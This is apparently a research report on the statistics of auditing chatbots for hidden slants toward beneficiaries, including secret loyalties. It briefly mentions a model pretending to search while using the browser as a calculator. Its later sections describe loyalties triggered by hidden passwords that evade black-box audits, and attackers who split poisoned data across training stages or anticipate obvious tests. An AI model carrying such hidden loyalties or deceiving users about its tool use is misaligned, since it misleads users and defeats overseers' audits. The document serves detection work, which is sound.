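ChatGPT would supply the two billion conversations in less than two days. Conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, contain about 2.5 exchanges on average, and at that ratio three billion messages a day make about 1.2 billion conversations. Without filtering, the same audit would take about 450 years of traffic. In practice, the filtered audit would take longer than the two-day estimate, because two countries account for only part of the traffic and some people ask the same thing repeatedly. Repeated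 conversations with one user are related in the same way as repeated answers to one prompt, so the auditor should count users as well as conversations.

The filter has to be very accurate. Suppose it wrongly lets through one irrelevant conversation in 1,000. For a topic with a 1% share, about a tenth of the selected conversations would be irrelevant, which does little harm. For a topic that comes up once in 100,000 conversations, the filter would select about 100 irrelevant conversations for every relevant one, and the gap would shrink to 0.02 points again.

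A language model can solve this as a second filter, reading only the conversations that a keyword search selects. Reading all two billion conversations at half a cent each would cost about $10 million, but a keyword search with that error rate would leave only about two million to read, which would cost about $10,000. Both filters should select on the user's question and ignore the answer. If they selected conversations in which the answer mentioned supplier B, the auditor would never see the cases where the model left B out.

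### Why recorded answers can mislead

Real traffic is subject to confounding. Unlike in a paired-prompt audit, the two sides don't get the same questions, and the difference between the questions can look like a slant.

Suppose the model treats suppliers A and B alike. When a user asks about either one, the model recommends it 60% of the time to experienced buyers and 40% of the time to beginners, who get more warnings. If experienced buyers ask 55% of the questions about A and 45% of those about B, the model will recommend A in 51% of the conversations about A, and B in 49% of the conversations about B. This two-point gap comes from confounding, since the mix of users differs between the suppliers but the model's treatment of them does not. Confounding can also hide a real slant if the favoured supplier attracts more beginners.

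According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people with typically feminine names send considerably more messages than people with typically masculine names in Brazil, Colombia and Poland, while the reverse is true in Pakistan and Bangladesh. A worldwide comparison of answers to women and men would therefore also reflect differences between countries and languages, such as Brazil and Pakistan, or Portuguese and Urdu. Language alone could produce a gap, since Martorell and colleagues found that it had large effects on refusals in individual models. OpenAI also has to infer users' gender from their names, because it does not ask for it.

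An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing only conversations in the same language and country and on the same subject. This corrects only for differences the auditor can observe. The records may not show whether a buyer is experienced, for example, and the wording of a question is an imperfect clue.

### Replaying real prompts with one feature changed

Auditors can avoid most confounding by replaying real prompts. They take a user's prompt, change one feature, and have the model answer both versions. The two sets of prompts then come from the same people, as in a paired-prompt audit, but are based on questions that users really asked.

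It also needs far less traffic. With 10% discordant pairs, detecting a two-point gap takes 1,962 prompts. For a topic that comes up once in 100,000 conversations, the auditor would need to search about 196 million conversations, or about four hours of ChatGPT's traffic, instead of two billion.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used this method at OpenAI to test whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. ChatGPT can get a name from its memory of earlier chats or from a profile the user wrote, and at the time it had access to one in about 15% of chats. The researchers first had a language model sort about 11.4 million real prompts. About 30% fell into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They kept up to 20,000 prompts per task and a random sample of 100,000 from the full set, 1.1 million in all.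 All were in English and came from paying users who had allowed such analysis.

Six models then answered the prompts as if the user had a different name. The researchers used 30 names to compare women and men and 320 to compare racial groups. For each prompt, they randomly chose two names from each group. They replayed only the first message of each conversation. If the model's first answer changes, the user might have replied differently, so the rest of the recorded conversation may no longer fit.

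GPT-4o compared the answers without being shown which name had received each one. In an earlier version of the comparison that revealed the groups, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the group labels.

Eloundou and colleagues' main measure was the rate of stereotypes minus the rate of reversed stereotypes, which is zero when names have no effect. For example, one prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which the model sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. If it chose between them at random, a quarter of the pairs would give education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man, and another quarter would do the opposite, so the two rates would cancel.

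The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for random prompts. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. An audit that reported only the overall figure would have missed a rate at least 20 times as high on one common task. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or race in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity.

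They also looked for differences too small to notice in any one pair. A language model proposed features that might differ, then judged which answer in each pair had more of each feature. Across the random sample, GPT-4o mini's answer for the woman's name used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, with ties counted as half. In stories, the version for the woman's name was more likely to have a female main character in 52.7% of pairs. These slants are similar in size to the one in the supplier example. A sample of 100,000 prompts is large enough to detect a slant of about 0.4 percentage points, before any correction for the number of features tested, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in language.

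People probably would not notice the same difference. The grader and human raters agreed on which answer was simpler only 58% of the time, compared with 90% for the direction of gender stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues treat the list of small differences as a proof of concept. Even so, a low rate of visibly biased answers is weak evidence against a slant, since the same method found almost no harmful stereotypes in random chats but did find a consistent tilt in how the model wrote.

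Women and men may write in different styles and ask about different subjects, and a model could respond to those differences without knowing any names. Swapping names in a replay can't detect a slant of this kind, because the style and subject stay the same. The swap avoids confounding by measuring only the effect of the name.

Swapping suppliers is harder than swapping users' names. A buyer who asks about supplier B may mention its factory in Leeds or last year's late delivery, and these details become false when the auditor replaces "B" with "A". The auditor has to discard such prompts or change the details too. It also helps to swap in both directions, from A to B as well as from B to A.

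OpenAI still runs a version of the names test, but no longer on a broad sample of traffic. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a set of just over 600 prompts, chosen because they produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. The user gives a name, then makes a request. Because the prompts are about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1, and its differences from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within the margin of error.

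This is an easy way to check that an old problem has not returned. However, a newer model may be biased on different prompts than GPT-4o mini was, and dividing by ten assumes that the ratio is the same for every model. With 600 prompts, a test with two possible answers can reliably detect only tilts of about 5.7 points or more, so it would probably miss the 52.1% result from the original study.

### How closely a replay matches the product

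A replay can miss a slant if its conditions differ from those of the real product. In the names study, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's written profile. Outside auditors can imitate the profile in their prompts, but Eloundou and colleagues warn that auditors cannot fully reproduce the memory feature.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how inaccurate replays can be. They kept the user's side of each conversation and replaced the model to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, then checked the predictions against real traffic after each release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools.

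The predictions were typically within a factor of about two of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the replay software and the real product caused most of the largest errors. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the software differences, no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

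An error of that size would hide a small slant, since a rise from 50% to 52% is a factor of only 1.04. A replay that swaps suppliers is less vulnerable, because both versions run in the same software and much of the error should cancel. The error would not cancel if the slant came from a part of the product that the replay leaves out. For example, a replay without web search cannot detect a search system that favours A.

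Williams and colleagues also excluded from the sample business accounts (such as a purchasing manager's company account), programmers' direct use of the models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million.

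### Analysing logs without reading them

Conversations contain medical, financial and personal details, so providers limit who may see them. Some publish totals instead. *Clio* (2024) describes a system from Anthropic that uses language models to remove personal details from conversations and reports only groups above a minimum size. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories for its usage statistics and publishes figures for regions within countries only where its privacy thresholds allow.

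Minimum group sizes protect the privacy of people with unusual problems, but they also remove narrow topics. A topic that comes up once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, and a strict threshold would remove it. Broad categories can also hide narrow topics. A category for all shopping questions would mix questions about the two suppliers with questions about thousands of other products.

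Privacy need not prevent an audit, however, because McNemar's test uses only the two counts of discordant pairs. A provider could run the replay on its own computers and release just those counts. It could also add a small random amount to each, a technique called differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a single user. With 480 discordant pairs, the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 22 from chance alone. If each user supplied one pair, noise of one or two pairs would hardly affect the result. Outsiders would still have to trust the provider's filter and grader, since they could not read the answers.

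Removing personal details can distort the results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. If the redaction software also deleted company names, an audit for slant toward particular suppliers would have trouble identifying which ones the model favored.

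### Public conversation sets

Outside researchers can use conversations that people have agreed to share. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the chats. The resulting set contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, 478,498 of them in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Most of the conversations are a single exchange (*WildFeedback*, 2024), so they are easy to replay.

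A million conversations are enough to audit only broad topics. If 1% of the English ones concern a topic, the auditor has about 4,800 prompts and can detect a gap of 1.3 percentage points by swapping names, assuming 10% of the pairs are discordant. If only 0.1% concern the topic, there are about 480 prompts and the smallest detectable gap is roughly 4 points. A topic that comes up once in 100,000 conversations would have about five prompts, too few for any useful test.

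The users are not typical either. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public set, but notes that it required no account and had looser limits than ChatGPT. This may have attracted people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, or people who wanted to test what the model would refuse. ShareGPT, another public set, contains only conversations that users chose to share (*Trust No Bot*, 2024), and people may be more likely to share surprising or entertaining answers.

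A later version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations, but the gain was not proportional to its size. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily activity towards the end of the dataset, much of it apparently not ordinary conversation, and used only the data from before September 2024. It also removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 internet addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or extremely heavy users. Counting all of these conversations as independent would greatly overstate the precision of an audit's result.

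WildChat's recorded answers come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they can't be used to assess current models, but its prompts can be given to newer ones. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 WildChat prompts each and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Public prompts are a usable but rough substitute for private ones, at least for ChatGPT.

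Researchers can also pay users for their chat histories. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people sold access to their ChatGPT or Gemini conversations through a data company, which removed direct identifiers before passing them on. Unlike a replay, these histories contain the answers that the real product gave, including any effects of memory and web search. However, the sellers may not resemble other users, and comparisons of the answers they received are again open to confounding. These histories are most useful as a check on a replay. If a replay shows that a model favours supplier A, an auditor can look for the same tilt in the answers the sellers received.

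## Can an audit find a slant without knowing where to look?

An auditor can search for a slant without suspecting anyone in particular, but only among the beneficiaries, subjects and conditions they have listed. Covering 50 beneficiaries and 20 subjects takes tens of millions of probes if the slant is two percentage points, and one or two million if it is ten. The number is large mainly because the auditor must test every combination. The stricter threshold that a wide search requires only triples the number of probes per test. Researchers disagree about whether such a search could find a secret loyalty, mainly because nobody can list all the conditions that might activate one.

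### The size of the search

The size of the search space is the number of beneficiaries times the number of domains times the number of conditions. A domain is a subject, such as procurement or sanctions, and a condition is a circumstance in which the slant appears, such as a particular language, system prompt or type of user. For each combination, or cell, the auditor has to compare the beneficiary with a suitable rival.

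Suppose the auditor lists 50 beneficiaries and 20 domains and tests them under one condition, ordinary prompts in English. That makes 1,000 cells. If the model is even-handed in all of them and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will look slanted by chance. A Bonferroni correction prevents this by lowering the threshold in each cell to 0.005%. The observed gap then has to exceed 4.06 standard errors instead of 1.96. Adding 0.84 for 80% power gives 4.90 instead of 2.80, and the number of probes grows with the square:

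(4.90 / 2.80)² ≈ 3.06.

Correcting for 1,000 cells raises the number of unpaired probes needed to detect a two-point slant from 19,622 to about 60,000 per cell, or about 60 million for the whole search. The correction only triples the number per cell because large chance errors are extremely rare, so a slightly higher threshold excludes most of them. Even for a million cells, it would raise that number only about fivefold. The total depends mainly on the number of cells. Testing under ten conditions instead of one would create 10,000 cells and bring the total to about 730 million probes.

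Correcting for the number of tests can change an audit's conclusions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether any of 281 attributes affected the loan decisions of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. One test showed a 2.2-point advantage for women (p = 0.003) and another a 1.8-point advantage for African-American applicants (p = 0.002). Either result would look convincing on its own, but 281 tests of an unbiased model would produce about one p-value that low by chance. Both p-values were well above the corrected threshold of 0.00018.

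An auditor can also use fewer probes by sharing them between cells. If the 50 beneficiaries are comparable, such as firms in one trade, the auditor can compare each with the average of the other 49, as Elbouanani and colleagues did with names. The auditor then needs no separate answers about rivals, and the total falls from 60 million to about 15 million. The auditor can also use the same prompts for every firm, which takes 20 sets of prompts, one for each domain, instead of 1,000.

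### Screening first, then confirming

Most cells in a wide search probably contain no slant worth finding, so testing all of them to the highest standard is wasteful. In a screen-and-confirm design, the auditor tests every cell loosely, then retests the flagged cells on new data.

Suppose a cell passes the screen if its p-value is below 10%. About 100 of the 1,000 cells will pass by chance. In the second stage, confirmation, the auditor corrects for only about 100 tests, so the threshold is 0.05%. A slanted cell has to pass both stages, so if each has 90% power, the overall power is 81%. Screening takes about 21.4 million probes and confirmation about 5.7 million, for a total of about 27 million.

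| Design for 1,000 cells | 2-point slant, unpaired | 2-point slant, paired, 10% discordant | 10-point slant, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, about 50 false positives | 19.6 million | 3.9 million | 785,000 |
| Bonferroni correction, one stage | 60 million | 12 million | 2.4 million |
| Screen and confirm | 27 million | 5.4 million | 1.1 million |

At half a cent per probe, the screen-and-confirm search for a two-point slant costs about $135,000 unpaired and $27,000 paired. Searching for a ten-point slant takes 1/25 as many probes, so the unpaired search costs about $5,400.

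The second stage should use new prompts as well as new answers. Some cells will have passed the first stage because a few of their prompts happened to favor the beneficiary, and reusing those prompts would repeat the error.

Geneticists use similar designs to search for DNA markers linked to a disease. Stanhope and Skol (2012), in *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs*, calculated savings of up to 80% over testing every marker in one stage. Their designs combine the data from both stages in the final test. This is more efficient than discarding the screening data, but it requires an adjustment because the markers that passed the screen did so partly by chance.

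Zehetmayer and Posch (2012), in *False discovery rate control in two-stage designs*, simulated both approaches. When 5% of the effects were real and the top 1% of candidates went forward, combining the data from both stages found between 17% and 58% more of the real effects than using only the new data. But when five or fewer candidates went forward, the share of false findings from the combined data could reach 11% instead of the intended 5%. Using only the new data kept that share within the limit in every simulation. An auditor who may accuse a company of favouritism has good reason to use only the new data, even though this may miss more real effects.

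New data can also help an auditor who doesn't know how to divide the subjects into domains. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) suggests splitting the records in two. The auditor searches one half for groups with unusual results, for example by fitting a decision tree and treating the records at the end of each branch as a group, then tests those groups on the other half.

### Allowing a few false findings

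A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. An auditor who only wants a list of cells to investigate can accept a few false positives, as long as most of the list is right. That auditor can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false.

Auditors usually control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With 1,000 cells and a 5% limit, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.00005, the second with 0.0001, the third with 0.00015 and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is below its threshold, then flags that cell and every cell with a smaller p-value. If this flags 40 cells, about two should be false positives on average.

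The number of probes saved depends on how many slants exist. If 50 of the 1,000 cells have a two-point slant, finding 80% of them takes about 38 million unpaired probes in one stage, compared with 60 million under Bonferroni. If only one cell is slanted, its p-value usually has to meet the first limit, which is the Bonferroni threshold, so the procedure needs almost as many probes as Bonferroni. It is therefore better suited to finding many small leanings from training data than one narrow loyalty.

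A search with millions of probes may also find slants too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, rather than whether it exceeds zero. They use one test for early screening, where missing a violation is the worse mistake, and another for formal certification, where a false accusation is worse. The certification test gives a lower bound for the gap. If the tolerance is one point, a lower bound of 1.3 points establishes a violation, but a lower bound of 0.4 points establishes only that a slant exists.

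An audit that tolerates slants up to a set limit needs more probes, because only the part of the slant above the limit counts. Showing that a two-point slant exceeds one point takes about four times as many probes as showing that it exceeds zero.

### Pooling domains

If a model favours a beneficiary in many domains, the auditor can pool the results. Pooling all 20 domains leaves 50 tests, one for each beneficiary. Detecting a slant of two points in every domain then takes about 43,000 unpaired probes per beneficiary, or about 2.1 million in total.

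Pooling works badly for a narrow slant. If the two-point slant exists in only one of the 20 domains, the pooled gap is 0.1 points and the search takes more than 850 million probes. The slant has to cover at least six domains before pooling needs fewer probes than the screen-and-confirm design, which takes 27 million.

Arcuschin and colleagues' main experiment suggests that some slants recur across tasks more consistently than others. They tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Preferences for women and for minority applicants appeared in all three tasks, though not in every model. Preferences for Spanish speakers, fluent English and formal writing did not consistently carry over from one task to another. Pooling the tasks would have made the first group of preferences easier to find but could have hidden the second.

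An auditor can combine the two approaches by testing each beneficiary across all domains, then testing individual domains only for beneficiaries that show a slant in the first test. Researchers who study gene activity use this method, which *stageR* adapts to experiments that test several hypotheses about each gene. They first test whether at least one of those hypotheses shows an effect. In a similar test for slants, a preference for A in one domain would not cancel a preference against A in another, as it would in a simple average. But the test would be less sensitive than the average to a weak slant shared by every domain.

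### Moving probes to the promising cells

During an audit, an auditor can use the results so far to drop cells that seem even-handed and send more probes to the rest. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for this, because they assume the number of probes was fixed in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who checks the p-value after every answer, and stops only when it is significant, will eventually report a slant even if none exists.

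E-values let an auditor check the results as often as they like by treating the evidence as the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose each prompt asks the model to choose between the beneficiary and an equal rival. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets 4% of the pot each time that the model will name the beneficiary. The pot grows by 4% if it does and shrinks by 4% if it does not. If the model is even-handed, the auditor gains nothing on average, and the chance that the pot ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore report a slant as soon as the pot reaches $20. With 1,000 cells, a Bonferroni correction raises the target for each cell to $20,000.

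If the model names the beneficiary 52% of the time, an auditor who keeps going will reach $20,000 after about 12,400 answers on average. The auditor can abandon an even-handed cell early, because the pot tends to shrink there. If the auditor gives up when the pot falls to 20 cents, the power is still about 80%, and an even-handed cell takes about 2,000 answers on average. Covering 1,000 cells then takes around two million answers, compared with 14 million in a one-stage audit that also looks only for slants in the beneficiary's favour. These figures assume that every answer comes from a new prompt and that the auditor guessed the size of the slant correctly. If the slant were smaller than the auditor guessed, the auditor would give up on a slanted cell more often.

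More elaborate methods also decide which cell to test next. Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, adapted ideas from choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In simulations, their method needed far fewer samples than dividing the samples equally. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, used e-values to extend the approach to more general hypotheses. Their method usually samples where the evidence is growing fastest, but some randomness keeps it returning to uncertain cases. Once it flags a cell, it stops testing that cell and never reverses the finding. They tried it on joke ratings and on detecting watermarked text, so how much it would reduce the samples needed to search for slants is still unknown.

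Choosing each prompt based on the model's earlier answers can also help. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much better a model ranked texts about one group than about another. They trained two small models to match the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. They then sent the audited model the texts on which the two small models disagreed most.

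For a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased, this method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. For GPT-4.1-mini, which judged people's professions from biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. However, the true gaps there were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 was nearly as large as some of them. The method also needs texts with known correct answers and a numerical score for each, and it measures a gap the auditor has already chosen. It would let an auditor test some cells with fewer queries but would not identify which cells to include.

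### Letting a model propose the list

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of what to test. They showed a language model 30 job, loan or university applications from each dataset and asked which attributes might affect a decision. Other models then wrote versions of each application with an attribute added or removed. The researchers compared the audited model's decisions on these versions using McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. They kept only preferences that the model rarely gave as a reason in its written explanations.

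The search used about 2.29 million answers to the altered applications and cost $5,043, including preparing and checking them. It found 52 statistically significant preferences, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Many were the same preference tested with different names, pronouns or descriptions, so there were fewer than 52 distinct slants. Still, the search found some that earlier researchers had not thought to test for on these tasks, such as QwQ-32B's preference for job applicants who spoke Spanish.

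As a check, the researchers also put 40 hidden preferences into Gemma-3-27B's system prompt, and the method detected 34. Its stopping rules reduced the total amount of testing by about a third, a much smaller reduction than in the betting example. One reason is that the method stopped testing an attribute without a finding only when the estimated chance of a significant result fell below 1%.

The method's main limit is that it can't find a preference nobody proposes. A list of candidates drawn from loan applications will probably include gender and writing style, but not a particular defence contractor. Repeated runs with one model found a gender preference every time and an English-proficiency preference in four runs out of five, so a single run can miss slants that the method is able to find. Auditors can add their own candidates, and would have to do so to test for loyalty to a specific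 person or company.

### Using other models as controls

A cell can show a gap because the beneficiary deserves it or because all models learned the same association. Running the same prompts on other developers' models helps distinguish these cases from a slant specific to the suspect model. If the suspect model favours supplier A by five points and the others favour it by three on average, two points remain unexplained. Finke and Casper measured corporate favouritism this way.

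*Value Leakage* (2026) combines several controls in an experiment where models read a social media post and estimated the probability that large language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Each model gave 3,000 answers with no company tagged in the post, 3,000 with its own maker tagged and 15,000 with other companies tagged. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave about the same estimates whether or not the post tagged OpenAI.

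Controls should come from several developers, and auditors should report each model's results separately. Finke and Casper found a favouritism score of 0.133 for DeepSeek V3.2 but only 0.048 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference that the company average does not show.

Controls add noise. With one control model, the auditor needs twice as many answers from each model, or four times as many in total, to detect an unexplained difference of the same size. So it makes sense to run controls only on cells that have passed the earlier tests.

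If all the models share a slant, subtracting one from another removes the evidence for it. Shared errors are common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both gave a wrong answer, they chose the same one about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using the best models as controls does not avoid the problem.

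The May 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties, by contrast, should be uncorrelated across companies, because one principal is unlikely to have infiltrated every developer. Governments could then buy models from several companies and have them check one another's work. The essay acknowledges that this fails if one actor compromises all the leading developers, or if one company moves so far ahead that no comparable model exists. A difference between models also doesn't prove a loyalty, since developers use different training data and openly make different choices.

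### Can the auditor list everyone who might benefit?

The essay also suggests that the search is small enough to be manageable. It estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, who are senior officials in a few governments and the leaders of AI companies, or between 500 and 2,000 if every technical insider with access to training is included. An auditor could therefore list the candidates and test the model's loyalty to each. The essay argues that a loyal model would also have to misbehave in fairly predictable ways to be useful, and that realistic tests could provoke this misbehaviour.

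The table shows what this would cost for a two-point slant in any of 20 domains, with unpaired probes at half a cent each.

| Candidates | Cells | Probes, one stage | Probes, screen and confirm | Cost of screen and confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 28 million | 13 million | $67,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 60 million | 27 million | $135,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 730 million | 285 million | $1.4 million |
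| 2,000 | 40,000 | 3.2 billion | 1.2 billion | $5.9 million |

A large developer or a government could afford any of these searches, but the estimates leave out most of the work. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* agrees that the candidates can be listed but argues that checking each one takes much more work than checking for an ordinary backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a fixed trigger switches on. If an auditor knows the trigger, one prompt may be enough to confirm the backdoor. Testing for a loyalty takes a varied set of situations in which the principal has something to gain, and an analysis that separates consistent favouritism from noise. The auditor also could not use the same prompts for a head of state and an engineer at an AI company, because they would want different things from a model.

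*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* also says the short list helps auditors, but warns that a competent attacker would expect the obvious tests. A model that treats a candidate normally in a standard test may therefore treat that candidate differently elsewhere.

The conditions are a more serious obstacle because they can't be listed, as the candidates can. A loyalty might appear only after a password, and the number of possible passwords is practically unlimited. The essay's figure of 25 covers only the candidates, which are one of the three dimensions of the search. That figure is a good guide to the difficulty if the loyalty is active in ordinary conversations, but if the loyalty depends on an unknown signal, an auditor could test all 25 candidates in every domain and find nothing.

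Zhou and colleagues formally describe what passing an audit would prove. One confirmed failure shows that a model has a problem, but a pass certifies the model only if the auditor's method would eventually find a failure whenever one exists. Their guarantee also covers only groups of prompts that make up at least a chosen share of all prompts. Prompts containing a password that almost nobody types fall below any practical minimum, so the guarantee is much more useful for slants in ordinary use than for loyalties with a hidden trigger.

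Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this question directly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Their black-box auditors found nothing when they weren't told who the beneficiary was, and little even when they were. Each basic test used 30 answers, and finding zero cases in 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

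## Can an audit tell when and why a slant appeared?

An audit can often date a slant if someone was collecting answers before it appeared. Finding the cause is harder. Auditors can narrow the source to a stage of training or an instruction in the system prompt by comparing versions of a model that differ in one respect, but they can't tell from answers alone whether anyone intended the slant.

### Comparisons that narrow down the cause

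Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot names supplier A in 52% of cases where A and B are equally good. That figure could result from lopsided training data, post-training, a sentence in the system prompt, a web search that returns more pages about A, or a secret loyalty. More probes would make the figure more precise, but to identify the cause, the auditor has to repeat the audit under different conditions.

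| Where the slant appears | What this largely rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| In the post-trained model but not its base model | The original training data as the only cause | An accident or a deliberate choice in post-training |
| In the new version but not the old one | Anything that stayed the same, such as the search sources | Retraining, a new system prompt or new software |
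| Only with the provider's system prompt | The model's weights as the only cause | A deliberate instruction, or an innocent one with a side effect |
| Only in one developer's model | Data and web sources that all developers share | Any of that developer's own choices, or tampering by someone else |

Each comparison has weaknesses. A base model continues a text instead of answering questions, so the auditor needs a format that works for both models, such as a sentence to complete. An attacker could also divide the harmful data between pretraining and post-training so that neither stage looks suspicious alone, a risk described in the research agenda on secret loyalties. The slant would then seem to come entirely from post-training, even though pretraining was part of the cause.

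An auditor can easily test the system prompt's effect if the provider publishes it, by running the model with and without it. If the prompt is secret, the auditor can only compare the provider's chatbot with the bare model, and the two may also differ in their search tools, filters and memory. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Metaxa and Engler (2026) add the user interface to these influences, because how a product cites and displays its sources can affect what readers take from an answer.

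Causes can also combine. An instruction in the prompt to "trust your own values" favours no side, but it could strengthen a slant that was already in the weights. The slant would then appear only with the prompt, even though its direction came from the weights.

A common statistical mistake is to blame an update because the slant is significant in the new version but not in the old one, without testing whether the two slants differ. Suppose the auditor has 1,962 pairs from each version, with 10% of them discordant. The old version favours A by 1.0 point (p ≈ 0.16) and the new one by 2.0 points (p ≈ 0.005). Only the new version's slant is significant, but the two slants differ by one point, with a standard error of about one point, so the update may have changed nothing (p ≈ 0.32). Detecting a two-point change with 80% power takes about 3,900 pairs per version, twice as many as detecting a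 two-point slant in a single version.

### A test for ideological steering

Before deciding which slants to measure, an auditor may want to know whether a provider has started steering its model. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a test for this purpose. Levin and colleagues designed the original to check whether a company was using someone else's system prompt. The test needs only the model's answers.

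The auditor chooses a few open questions on a topic and asks each one several times, both before and after the suspected change. An embedding model then converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Averaging the vectors in each batch gives μ₁ and μ₂, and the test statistic is their cosine similarity:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ × ‖μ₂‖).

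A similarity s of 1 means that the two averages point in the same direction. To find out how low s could fall by chance, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, divides them at random into two new batches and recalculates s, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an s at least as low as the observed one. Because the answers are shuffled only within each question, differences between questions cannot count as evidence of a change.

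Kröger and Barkett tested the method on models whose system prompts they had changed. Some of the religious prompts were blunt, for example telling the model that it was a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. The political prompts gave the model sympathy for a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this sympathy. The political questions were about general topics, such as the government's role in reducing inequality, and never about the theory itself. For Grok 4, they added conservative Christian instructions to xAI's published prompt. Each experiment used five questions.

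| Change to the system prompt | Models | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious viewpoint | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden sympathy for a conspiracy theory | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian instructions | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These results are strong, but they apply to large changes. All 37 Grok comparisons used the same altered prompt, so they show that the test reliably detects that one alteration. The false-alarm figures come from comparisons in which the system prompt stayed the same, so they don't show how often a harmless edit would set off the test. Harmless edits would probably do so quite often, since Kröger and Barkett note that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. An auditor could measure how often this happens by including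 neutral rewordings of the prompt, as in a paraphrase baseline.

The statistic is also unsigned, so a low similarity doesn't show which side gained, or even that the change was political. It is also poorly suited to small slants. If a model goes from naming A 50% of the time to 52%, the average vector moves by only a fiftieth of the distance between a typical answer that names A and one that names B. Ordinary variation in wording could easily hide that movement, whereas an auditor who counts recommendations can ignore the wording. The test is therefore better used to flag a change, which a signed audit can then examine.

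### Watching a model over time

Comparing a model with an earlier version requires answers collected before the provider replaced that version, because nobody can query it afterward. This is central to Metaxa and Engler's case for monitoring, by which they mean asking the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers. They argue that providers change their products often, sometimes without notice, and that most answers disappear unless someone records them. A model's answers also depend on the filters and other software around it, and on what the product remembers about each user.

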